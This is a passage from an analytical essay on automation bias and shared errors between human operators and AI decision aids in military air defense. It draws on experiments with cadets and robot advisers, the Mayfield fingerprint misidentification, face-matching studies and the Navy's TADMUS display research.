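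The paper's other main finding is that participants rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, which it presents as evidence of algorithm aversion. The counts make this doubtful. The cadets had 516 easier rounds with an AI, and the AI should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 cases of aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds in which the AI was right, far worse than guessing. More likely, the count includes many cases in which a cadet had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, so the cadet had no reason to switch.

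### A robot that answered at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a robot adviser whose advice was worthless. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight pictures in turn, each for about two-thirds of a second and each with a symbol for an enemy or a civilian ally. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. After the robot gave its advice, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

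The robot introduced itself as fallible, but it agreed or disagreed at random over the 12 rounds. Participants did not find out during the task whether they had been right.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, at a university | 423, online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
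| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Confidence after the robot agreed | +16 points | +16 points |
| Confidence after resisting the robot | −9 points | −8 points |

The 41.3 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the others. If participants had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, about 45 percent would have been correct afterward. They were more likely to reverse wrong answers, so more than 45 percent should have been correct. Either way, the robot's advice clearly did harm, because people who ignored it would have kept their original accuracy.

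The first experiment found no difference in how much people followed advice from a life-sized robot in the room and from one projected on a screen. In the second, people reversed 68 percent of their answers when a talking, humanlike robot disagreed and 65 percent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. An aid on a warship would therefore have much the same influence without a face or a voice.

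Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and point out that participants could have concluded from the frequent disagreements that the robot was faulty, but that would have been difficult in 12 rounds. A robot that was right 90 percent of the time would have agreed with a typical participant in the first experiment about eight times, and the random robot about six. Participants in the second experiment also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Deferring to the robot made sense given that belief, but they were mistaken to rate it so highly without having seen it get any answers right.

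The robot was equally likely to agree whether the participant was right or wrong, so its agreement had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. In the first experiment, a participant with a 72 percent chance of being right still had a 72 percent chance after the robot agreed, yet confidence rose by 16 points on a 100-point scale. The added confidence also did not help people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In both experiments, once the analysis accounted for the robot's response, confidence rose slightly more, or fell slightly less, among people whose first answer had been wrong.

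In these experiments, participants and the robot must have made many of the same errors. Between a quarter and a third of participants' first answers were wrong, and the robot endorsed half of those wrong answers, about 1,100 across the two experiments. Participants probably kept nearly all of them, since they kept nearly every answer the robot endorsed. But the errors coincided by chance. The robot was not biased toward reporting enemies, and the experimenters had told participants to expect both enemies and civilians.

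### The errors that automation bias leaves out

Because there were only two possible answers, a cadet could switch to the AI's wrong answer only after starting with the right one. The West Point measure therefore excludes cases in which the cadet and the AI made the same mistake from the start.

The example from probability theory shows how much this can hide. A false alert led a crew and an AI each to mistake 40 percent of airliners for threats, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. In every 100 airliners, their first judgments would be:

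| | AI says "airliner" | AI says "threat" |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew says "airliner"** | 48 | 12 |
| **Crew says "threat"** | 12 | 28 |

Suppose the crew gives way to the AI in a third of disagreements. It then switches to the AI's wrong answer four times, which count as four cases of automation bias. The 28 shared errors do not count, although they account for most of the 40 airliners that the crew finally calls threats. Without the alert, the same calculation gives about three cases of automation bias and 12 shared errors, so the alert more than doubles the shared errors but barely changes the standard measure.

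The West Point study may have recorded shared errors as successes. It labels a round a "correct reject" when the AI is wrong and the participant does not switch. If its counts include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed, as the figures for algorithm aversion suggest, a cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it would count as having rejected bad advice.

An experiment to capture these errors would have to create the shared expectation. Researchers could falsely tell half the crews that intelligence predicts an attack within the hour, and give the others a routine briefing. They could build the same expectation into some of the AI aids by lowering the threshold for reporting a threat. Every crew would watch the same recorded tracks. Most would be airliners, but a few would be attackers, so that a crew could not do well by never firing.

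| | No AI | AI without the warning | AI with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine briefing** | A | B | C |
| **False warning** | D | E | F |

Comparing F with D would show whether an AI with the same false expectation leads to more attacks on airliners than the briefing alone. Comparing F with E would show how much worse a crew performs when its AI has received the warning too. The researchers should also record whether operators look up the altitude after the AI agrees with them, and whether they change their minds when the aircraft starts to climb. Some crews should see the AI's label before giving their own answer, as they often would on a ship.

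Each group in such an experiment would need nearly 400 independent judgments for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in false alarms from 40 to 50 percent. If each crew judged 20 airliners, that would mean about 20 crews per group, or 120 in all. The real number would be higher, because a crew that misjudges one airliner is more likely to misjudge the next. Few navies could spare that many crews, which may be one reason researchers rely on students and surveys.

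### Trials with serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*), the largest recent experiment with military personnel, tested 2,015 Israeli participants on a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, they showed strong algorithm aversion, or distrust of the AI, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's output reduced the aversion.

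One of the researchers behind what appears to be the same study wrote in a Carnegie Endowment article (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers. This preference is a mistake only if the aid is at least as reliable as the officers. Greater trust in human sources could also make a shared expectation harder to correct if those sources had issued the false warning and the aid had not received it.

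The US Air Force has run a series of trials in Las Vegas with software developers and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in combat. An official quoted by AFCEA, a military communications association, said that in the first trial, in 2025, AI tools cut average decision time to a seventh and made errors about as often as humans did. In the second, the tools chose weapons for targets already identified and again matched human accuracy, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

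Readers cannot tell from the published accounts whether the people and the machines failed on the same problems, so the equal error rates are little help in judging how well either could check the other.

The third trial, in September 2025, had American, Canadian and British operators. The best software produced workable battle plans 97 percent of the time, in under a minute. People working without it took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). These figures compare the best software with typical human performance, so they don't measure how well people spotted the software's bad plans.

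A larger trial in May 2026 combined several of these tools. One captain said a team that had needed almost an hour for one task could now do five or six in that time (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). In July the program's director said analysis of the data was continuing (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further trial in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, but gives no error rates.

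None of these accounts mentions an attempt to vary what the operators expected. Most of the tasks also began after identification, the step at which the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg went wrong. A fast tool for matching weapons to targets would have sped up either crew's attack on the misidentified aircraft. Adelman's older experiments with Patriot officers are still more relevant to the problem, because they varied the order in which officers received information about an unidentified aircraft.

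### From a still image to a combat information center

The survey tasks leave out much of what goes wrong in a real engagement. Participants judged still pictures of aircraft, whereas a crew watches a track for several minutes and has to notice changes such as a rise in altitude. Participants also did not have to pass a reading to a colleague or decide whether to interrupt a captain. The surveys could not show scenario fulfillment in the strict sense, because they did not ask people to report a number that was in front of them.

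Holbrook's task also differs from a ship crew's because the symbol had disappeared, so participants could compare the robot's opinion only with a faint memory. An air-defense operator can usually call up the altitude and speed again. The reversal rates of 58 and 67 percent are therefore probably too high for an operator who looks at the display, though they may be closer to right for one who has no time to look.

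Participants were also not under attack themselves. They could kill innocent people by firing, and a reminder that children might die encouraged them to take this seriously. They were more willing to reverse an "enemy" identification than an "ally" one. A crew that believes it is under attack might instead be more willing to reverse a "friendly" identification.

Cadets are more like serving officers than the general public is, but they have not stood watch together or gone through a real alert. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for people to learn an aid's habits. A longer study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months, but on ethical decisions rather than identification.

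The exact rates are therefore a poor guide to what a crew would do. The rise in confidence after agreement is more likely to carry over to crews, since it appeared in both a laboratory and an online sample and required only that people thought the adviser was competent. A tired crew with seconds to decide would have even less reason to question an AI that agreed with it.

Based on the rates in the table, the cadets gave way to the AI in about 28 percent of disagreements, compared with about 46 percent for the civilians. The cadets' resistance is harder to interpret because it protects a crew only when the AI is wrong and the crew is right. If a false briefing has misled the crew and the AI has not received it, the same resistance would lead the crew to reject the only advice that could correct them.

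## What happens when an AI and a person make the same mistake?

A person who is already wrong may consult an AI that gives the same wrong answer. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on doctors who work with AI, calls this a false confirmation. The usual measure of automation bias leaves such errors out, and the shootdown investigations reveal little about them because nobody recorded what the crews thought before they saw the machine's output. Fingerprint and face examiners also work from a computer's suggestions, and their work provides better evidence because the images survive and other people can re-examine them to find out what misled the examiners.

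### The fingerprint from Madrid

On 11 March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked other countries to help identify it. On 19 March the FBI Laboratory attributed it to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. A court released him two weeks later, the day after Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

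The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reconstructed the mistake in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven places in the Spanish image where a ridge ended or split in two. A computer compared the pattern with the FBI's fingerprint files, which covered more than 47 million people, and returned 20 close candidates. Daoud's prints were not on file. Mayfield, whose prints the FBI held from a teenage arrest and military service, ranked fourth.

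As many as ten features of the print roughly matched both Mayfield's finger and Daoud's in position and direction. The investigators knew of no published case in which two people's prints had shared more than eight or nine, so Green had good reason to look more closely at Mayfield.

But Green then began to interpret the blurred parts of the print based on Mayfield's. He changed five of the seven features he had marked before the search, and each change made the print fit Mayfield's better. Daoud's prints later showed that four of those five original readings had been right. Green also marked five new features that had no counterpart on Daoud's finger, which brought the total from 10 to 15. The upper left of the print didn't match Mayfield's at all. The examiners decided that a separate touch had left that part, although the ridges continued across the gap.

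This is close to scenario fulfillment. Green first recorded correct readings, then replaced them with wrong ones once he expected a match, apparently in good faith. The features he had entered for the computer search preserved his first reading, much as the Vincennes's tapes preserved the airliner's altitude.

### Why three more experts agreed

The FBI required a second examiner to verify every identification, but that examiner knew what the first had concluded. John Massey, an experienced retired examiner working on contract, confirmed Green's result. Wieners, a unit chief, then reviewed it and agreed. He later admitted that his high regard for both colleagues had biased him. He also said he had not, since becoming chief in 2001, had to settle a single disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

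An international panel of fingerprint experts concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had "tainted" the later examinations, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had declined an interview, and several colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him. The investigators also pointed to Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent expert who had no reason to please the FBI and also identified Mayfield.

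Moses's agreement is weaker evidence than the investigators suggest. He was under no pressure from the laboratory, but he knew its conclusion, and he later described how "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He was also comparing the same two prints, which a computer had paired because they were alike. Even an expert who didn't know the FBI's conclusion would have seen much the same similarities.

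On 13 April the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the print with Mayfield's and found no match. Two days later, before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed, the FBI examiners repeated that they were "absolutely confident". By then they knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist, which they had not known when they identified him. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have re-examined the match more skeptically if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

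### The candidates most likely to fool a person

Some members of the panel thought the examiners had trusted the computer too much. The investigators rejected this because the computer had offered 20 candidates instead of one, and Green had searched for at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The danger came from selecting candidates by similarity, which will find the true source if that person is on file but will also find the strangers whose prints are most like the one from the crime.

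Suppose that one person in 10 million has a print similar enough to fool an examiner. If detectives find a suspect by other means, the chance that the suspect happens to be such a person is one in 10 million. In a file of N people, the chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^N

For 47 million people that is about 99 percent, and the file will contain between four and five of them on average. A good search program will put them near the top of its list. An examiner who then finds ten matching features is partly finding the same similarity the computer used to select the print. The same ten features would be much stronger evidence against a suspect whom detectives had found through a witness or a phone record.

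Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had served for 14 years on a board that investigated wrong identifications by certified examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. Smith didn't say how many correct identifications had also started with a search, so his figures don't give an error rate.

Software that searches for faces creates the same problem. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested the kind of search that the Australian Passport Office uses to catch people applying under a second name. The software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and picked the eight most similar faces. Half the time, the eight included an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find it or decide that it wasn't there.

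| Participants | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who used the software at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist face examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day but did no better than people who had never seen one. Length of service made no measurable difference. The specialists chose the wrong face less often than the others but missed the right one just as often.

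White and colleagues think the software made the task harder by choosing such convincing look-alikes. They didn't test lists of randomly chosen faces, so their explanation rests on a comparison with earlier studies, in which people had chosen the non-matching faces to include from much smaller collections. An unplanned result also fits the explanation. Participants did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants (52 percent against 48 percent), perhaps because the software had fewer similar faces to choose from.

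### How a label changes a judgment

The passport software picked out faces but did not state whether any of them was the applicant. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of stating an answer. They asked 376 volunteers to judge whether each of 12 difficult pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analyzed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the experimenters attributed to a computer or to another human. Each pair was labeled "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels contained no information about who was in the pictures.

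| Label | Strangers wrongly matched | Same person correctly matched | All pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |

The labels shifted people's threshold for declaring a match, as a false alert shifts a crew's threshold for reporting a threat. They had no clear effect on how well people could tell the faces apart. Average accuracy barely changed because the "same" label led to more correct matches as well as more wrong ones. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the labels were harmless.

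A label from a computer had the same effect as a label from a human, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) had earlier found that on-screen labels influenced people even when they were told to ignore them. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) replicated the effect and found that it grew when masks hid part of the face. People seem to rely on the machine more when the evidence is poor, which is also when the machine is more likely to be wrong.

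Fingerprint examiners respond to such cues too. Itiel Dror, a psychologist who studies forensic experts, gave five examiners pairs of prints from their own past cases but told them these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Three examiners reversed their earlier decisions, one called the prints inconclusive, and one kept the original answer, according to PBS's *Can unconscious bias undermine fingerprint analysis*. Five examiners are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that expecting a mismatch can lead examiners to miss a match.

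In a much larger study, *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror and colleagues added 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. The examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match appeared lower down. The computer's ranking therefore affected them without any label. This complicates the investigators' conclusion about Mayfield, because the order of a list of 20 candidates can still make some look more promising than others.

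### When the advice agrees with the person

Researchers can measure false confirmation only if they record what people think before showing them the advice. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. When the AI's advice resembled an expert's own mistaken estimate, the expert's final answer tended to be closer to the advice.

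Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. But an expert who ignored the AI would also end up close to any advice that resembled their first estimate, so closeness to the advice is a weaker measure of this bias than a drop in accuracy or a failure to recheck the image would be.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgments. The finding concerns trust and acceptance, not accuracy. People who are usually right can reasonably treat an AI's agreement with them as a sign that it is good. But if they share a bias with the AI, they will trust it more when it repeats their mistakes.

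In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured accuracy, switching and confidence in the same experiment. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants answered, saw a simulated face-recognition system's answer, and answered again. The system was right 92.3 percent of the time, and participants knew this. Its help raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, still well below the 92.3 percent they would have achieved by copying it every time.

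The system was wrong about six pairs, which gave 774 cases across all participants. In 138 of those cases (18 percent), participants switched from the right answer to the system's wrong one. These switches cut their accuracy on those pairs by roughly two-fifths, so their first answers must have been right only about 45 percent of the time. In the other 55 percent of cases, they had made the same mistake as the system before seeing its answer. Shared errors were therefore about three times as common as the switches that count as automation bias.

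The errors overlapped because Hua and colleagues used pairs for the system's errors that were especially difficult for a real face-recognition network, and evidently for people too. As Howard and colleagues also suggest, the same features of a face may mislead both people and software, which would make some of the software's errors hard for a person to catch.

In these figures, a person's agreement added little evidence that the system was right. When a participant's first answer matched the system's, both were right about 94 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the system was right overall. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 96 percent, so shared errors removed more than half of the gain expected from a second opinion.

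Participants became more confident after the advice, with "definitely" answers rising from 34 to 44 percent. Most of this confidence was justified, since the share of definite answers that were correct also rose, from 74 to 87 percent. But Holbrook's participants became more confident even when the robot that agreed with them was answering at random. Whether agreement should make a person more confident depends on how accurate the system is, which is hard to judge without feedback.

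The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Hua and colleagues found that people changed their answers on 17.7 percent of pairs after 2 seconds of viewing, compared with 14.8 percent after 10 seconds. But time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted the system's errors. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, also preregistered, found no significant effects of time pressure on reliance. In Rosbach's study, the link between matching advice and pathologists' final answers was weaker under time pressure. These results do not support the common assumption that haste makes false confirmation worse, but they don't rule it out either, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time and the pathology study was small.

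None of these studies deliberately gave people and machine the same false expectation, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) comes closer. It examines AI trained on data with too few examples of some outcomes, along with base-rate neglect, people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. The two biases interacted, so testing each one alone would not show their combined effect. An air-defense aid trained on too many attacks would pose a similar risk if its crew also forgot how rare attacks are.

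### From fingerprints to radar tracks

The FBI's examiners had far more time than any air-defense crew, but they spent it on the same two prints, and more time helps only if it brings in different evidence. A crew has an advantage because a moving aircraft, unlike a fingerprint, keeps producing new evidence. An airliner that looks like an attacker at 20 miles may have climbed several thousand feet by 10 miles. The new evidence helps only if the crew keeps checking the aircraft once the aid has agreed with them.

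Crews also have less room than fingerprint examiners to reinterpret what they see in good faith. Green was reading a blurred image in which a ridge might end or split, whereas an altitude readout is a number. Someone can still report the wrong number, as happened on the Vincennes, though probably less easily than an examiner can misread a smudge. The face and fingerprint results should apply more directly to aids that classify pictures from a drone or a ship's camera.

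In another respect, an air-defense crew is worse off than the volunteers in the face experiments, who could look at the photographs themselves. The crew sees mostly processed tracks, and a fault in the processing can mislead both the crew and the aid.

An aid that monitors all the traffic in a region also selects look-alikes, much as the fingerprint search did. Suppose one airliner in a thousand resembles an attacker closely enough to fool a crew. The Oman control center handled about 1,775 flights a week in July 1988, and with that much traffic the aid would pick out nearly two such airliners a week. If the crew checked the contact's speed, course and radio silence, all three would fit an attack, because the aid had chosen the contact for those features. The crew would therefore need to check something the aid had not used.

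Crews may also struggle to learn from such mistakes. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) describes an experiment in which 26 people commanded aircraft in a naval strategy game with two AI advisers. Players had 30 seconds for each decision, and when a game went badly they often blamed the wrong adviser or the wrong decision. The players at least saw a score at the end, and the FBI discovered its mistake only because Spanish police found Daoud, but a crew that has destroyed an aircraft may get no such feedback.

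## Which designs and procedures weaken a shared expectation?

Some remedies make a crew recheck the evidence they already have, while others add a judge or sensor that the expectation has not influenced. Rechecking would probably have been enough on the Vincennes, whose computers had the correct altitude, but it might not have been for the Patriot crews, whose main display showed an incoming missile.

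A remedy also has to fit the time available. Fogarty's investigation found that Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He was also fighting gunboats during that time, and a check that took a minute of his attention would have used more than a quarter of it.

### The display the Navy built after the Vincennes

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that researchers first put experienced officers through simulated missions with the equipment then in use. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some kept their first threat assessment regardless of later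 information. The two main explanations of the false descent on the Vincennes are a distorted reading and a mistaken track number, and trained officers made both kinds of error in the simulator.

The researchers then designed a display for the captain and the tactical action officer. One panel plotted a track's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path whenever an officer selected it. A revised version added an arrow to show whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending.

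The Vincennes case shows why a plot of altitude is better than a numerical readout. The airliner was climbing at roughly 1,300 feet a minute, so an officer who read its altitude twice, five seconds apart, would have seen a change of only about 100 feet. A plot of the previous three minutes would have shown at a glance a steady rise of about 4,000 feet.

Another panel, "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with what the officers would have to assume in order to accept it. For Flight 655, the list might have looked like this:

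| Supports "threat" | Counts against "threat" | Must be assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Left a military airfield; closing on the ship; no answer to warnings | Climbing; civil transponder code; inside an airway | An attacker is imitating an airliner |

The crew had been warned about that kind of attacker, so they might have accepted the assumption and fired anyway. But the panel's evidence came from the ship's data, so it would have contradicted the shouted reports of a descent.

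In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison distinguish a "status" display, which shows what is known, from a "command" display, which tells the user what to do. They mostly chose status displays, partly because officers wanted the raw data before deciding to engage. Jovchevski and colleagues review research that supports this choice, since automation bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis.

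### What eight teams did with it

Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display in four simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous contacts and little time. Each team had the display for two missions and only its usual equipment for the other two. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts in the early and middle parts of a mission, but not in the last part. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

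These results show that the display helped officers notice and respond to threats, which the crew of the Stark failed to do in time. They do not show that it stopped officers from firing on harmless aircraft, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Morrison and colleagues argue that the list of evidence makes such mistakes less likely, and the officers rated it highly for that purpose. But high user ratings are weak evidence, and the researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately.

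The teams also talked less and asked fewer questions about altitude, speed and transponder replies. Talking less could have helped on the Vincennes, where the air-warfare officer relied on what a colleague told him instead of his own screen.

The two panels take different amounts of time to use. Hutchins and colleagues intended the plot for quick decisions about whether to shoot and the list for more detailed analysis. The officers also found the list most helpful when they had time to use it. In the last 30 seconds before Rogers turned the key, only the plot would have been practical.

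Neither panel gave the crew a new source of evidence. If interference had created a false missile track, the plot would have shown that track as clearly as a real one.

### Does the layout of evidence matter?

People given a list of evidence for and against a hypothesis may still concentrate on the part they like. Cook and Smallman (2008) tested this in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis* with 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists. Participants read balanced sets of evidence and selected the items they considered most relevant. They favored items that supported the hypothesis, but less so when the evidence was in a graphical layout instead of text. Showing them how other analysts had rated each item did not significantly reduce the bias.

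Intelligence agencies use a more formal layout called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. Dhami (2019) describes it as one of several techniques the intelligence community adopted to help analysts avoid bias.

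Karvetski and Mandel (2023) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the grid for comparing hypotheses with evidence was adopted before it had been tested much. The grid's layout may matter too. In an experiment with 161 people, Dhami, Belton and colleagues, in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, found significantly less confirmation bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of the standard layout.

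A captain has no time to fill in a grid during an engagement, but software could fill it in. These experiments suggest that a navy should test several layouts with its own crews before choosing one. The TADMUS panel, for example, showed the evidence for one selected assessment at a time. If that assessment was "threat", an officer had to make an extra effort to check how well "airliner" explained the same data.

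### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A crew can protect its own judgment by recording it before the AI's label appears. The record also lets investigators check later whether the AI changed anyone's mind, much as the fingerprint examiner's original markings showed what he had seen before he expected a match.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this procedure in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The procedure did not lengthen the task, which is encouraging for a crew with little time, but it seems to have made the radiologists more attached to their first answers.

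Having the crew answer before they see the AI's answer does not weaken an expectation that both already share. In the earlier false-alert example, the crew and the AI both mistook 28 of every 100 airliners for threats in their first, separate judgments. This procedure would not prevent any of those 28 errors.

The system could reduce the double counting by asking operators how much more often an attacker would show the contact's behavior than an airliner would, instead of whether the contact is hostile. A computer would then combine their answers with the base rate, so that an intelligence warning entered the calculation only once. Psychologists built experimental systems on this principle in the 1960s, and in large simulations these outperformed systems in which people combined the evidence themselves. However, operators would have to estimate numbers under pressure, and a warning could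 still influence their estimates.

On a warship, the procedure would also hide a label for a few seconds. That delay is reasonable for an aircraft 40 miles away, but not for a missile that will hit in 30 seconds.

### An AI that must argue for the rival hypothesis

An AI critic is a program instructed to argue against a conclusion. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, added one to groups making decisions with advice from another AI. A critic that argued against the advising AI's recommendation showed potential to help groups rely on that AI more appropriately, and it usually added little to their perceived workload.

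In Batista and Griffiths's number-sequence experiment, people found the rule about twice as often when the chatbot chose examples at random as when it chose examples to contradict their guesses. If that result holds for other tasks, a crew would learn more from a fair sample of the evidence than from evidence chosen to contradict its belief.

A critic that always objects would object as readily to a correct identification as to a wrong one, so its objection has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence. Only the facts it raises can change the odds. On the Vincennes, a critic could have pointed out that the aircraft had climbed 4,000 feet in three minutes. On the Patriot display, a critic that read the same false track might have found few facts to raise, or might have invented some.

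Jovchevski and colleagues propose two related tools, "reflection machines" and "defeaters". A reflection machine questions users about their reasoning, while a defeater gives them a reason to doubt the recommendation. Both deliberately make it harder to accept advice without thinking. The extra effort is practical in a medical consultation, but a warship's captain can't hold a discussion with a program in the last minute of an engagement, when one short sentence with a number would be more useful.

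*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. An explanation that only supports the AI's answer gives the crew more reasons to believe what they already expected. An explanation that also lists the evidence against that answer should be less risky, though it too can make a poor assessment look thorough.

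### A source that has not received the warning

A navy could make the AI's opinion more independent by keeping the intelligence warning out of its calculation and giving it different training data or a different sensor. In the earlier example, a judge who had received the false alert mistook 40 percent of airliners for threats and recognized 97 percent of attackers. Without the alert, those figures were 20 and 90 percent. The table shows the results when one contact in ten is an attacker and the captain of an alerted crew fires only if the crew and the AI both report a threat.

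| AI used as the second judge | Airliners fired on | Attackers not fired on | Chance of attack when both report one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the alert; error correlation 0.5 | 28% | 4% | 27% |
| Does not have the alert; error correlation 0.5 | 18% | 10% | 36% |
| Does not have the alert; independent errors | 8% | 13% | 55% |

Keeping the alert out of the AI prevents about a third of the mistaken attacks, and making the errors independent prevents more than half of the rest. But the captain also fails to fire on more real attackers. The numbers are invented, but this trade-off occurs whenever a captain requires two assessments to agree before firing. A captain who treated the AI's disagreement as a reason to check rather than a veto could avoid some of those failures.

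Adding a second language model from another company may not make the errors independent, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. A second sensor is more promising. The frigate Sides had its own radar and was only 18 miles from the cruiser Vincennes. If someone on the Vincennes had asked the Sides for the aircraft's altitude, the answer would have taken a few seconds and contradicted the reports of a descent.

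A crew can avoid passing its expectation on to another ship by asking only for a reading, such as "What altitude do you have for track 4131?", rather than "Can you confirm an F-14?" The FBI's fingerprint examiners made the mistake of passing on their expectation when they told the verifier what the first examiner had concluded.

Other sensors help only if their reports reach the crew. In 2003 an Air Force radar plane correctly identified the F/A-18s, but Patriot never matched its own tracks with the radar plane's. The Gettysburg's data link had been down for three hours on the night it fired on friendly jets. A second source is most valuable when the ship's own picture is poor, which may also be when communications are failing.

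### Showing that a sensor has failed

In the earlier example based on the Gettysburg, knowing about the IFF fault cut the estimated chance of a missile from 85 to 16 percent. The ship's watch team did not know about the fault.

A display could make this correction without taking the captain's time. The revised TADMUS display would automatically update its list of available weapons if one went off line, and a ship's display could update the status of its IFF equipment in the same way. The ship could also test that equipment continuously against already identified aircraft. If ten friendly jets were in the air and the system was showing replies from only four, the display could show "4 of 10" beside every unidentified track.

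This would detect an intermittent fault in the ship's own equipment, but not a broken transponder on a single jet, such as the Tornado. It would also need a reliable count of friendly aircraft. On the Gettysburg, the data link that reports their positions was also unreliable, so the count might have had to come from the carrier's flight schedule.

### A crew member who challenges identifications

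U.S. Fleet Forces Command noted a lack of "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg. One remedy is to give one person the job of challenging every hostile identification. In the experiments on pairs of students, a copilot who also had arithmetic to do did not reduce the pilot's errors, which suggests that this person should have no other task. Such a role would be hard to staff. A Navy official told Breaking Defense that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

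A challenger will often be wrong, and a crew that judges challengers only by how often they are right may learn to ignore their objections. Suppose that 90 of every 100 hostile identifications are correct, and that the challenger objects to eight of the ten wrong ones and nine of the correct ones. More than half of the objections are then mistaken, but an objection still raises the chance that the identification is wrong from 10 percent to 47 percent, which is plenty of reason to check again.

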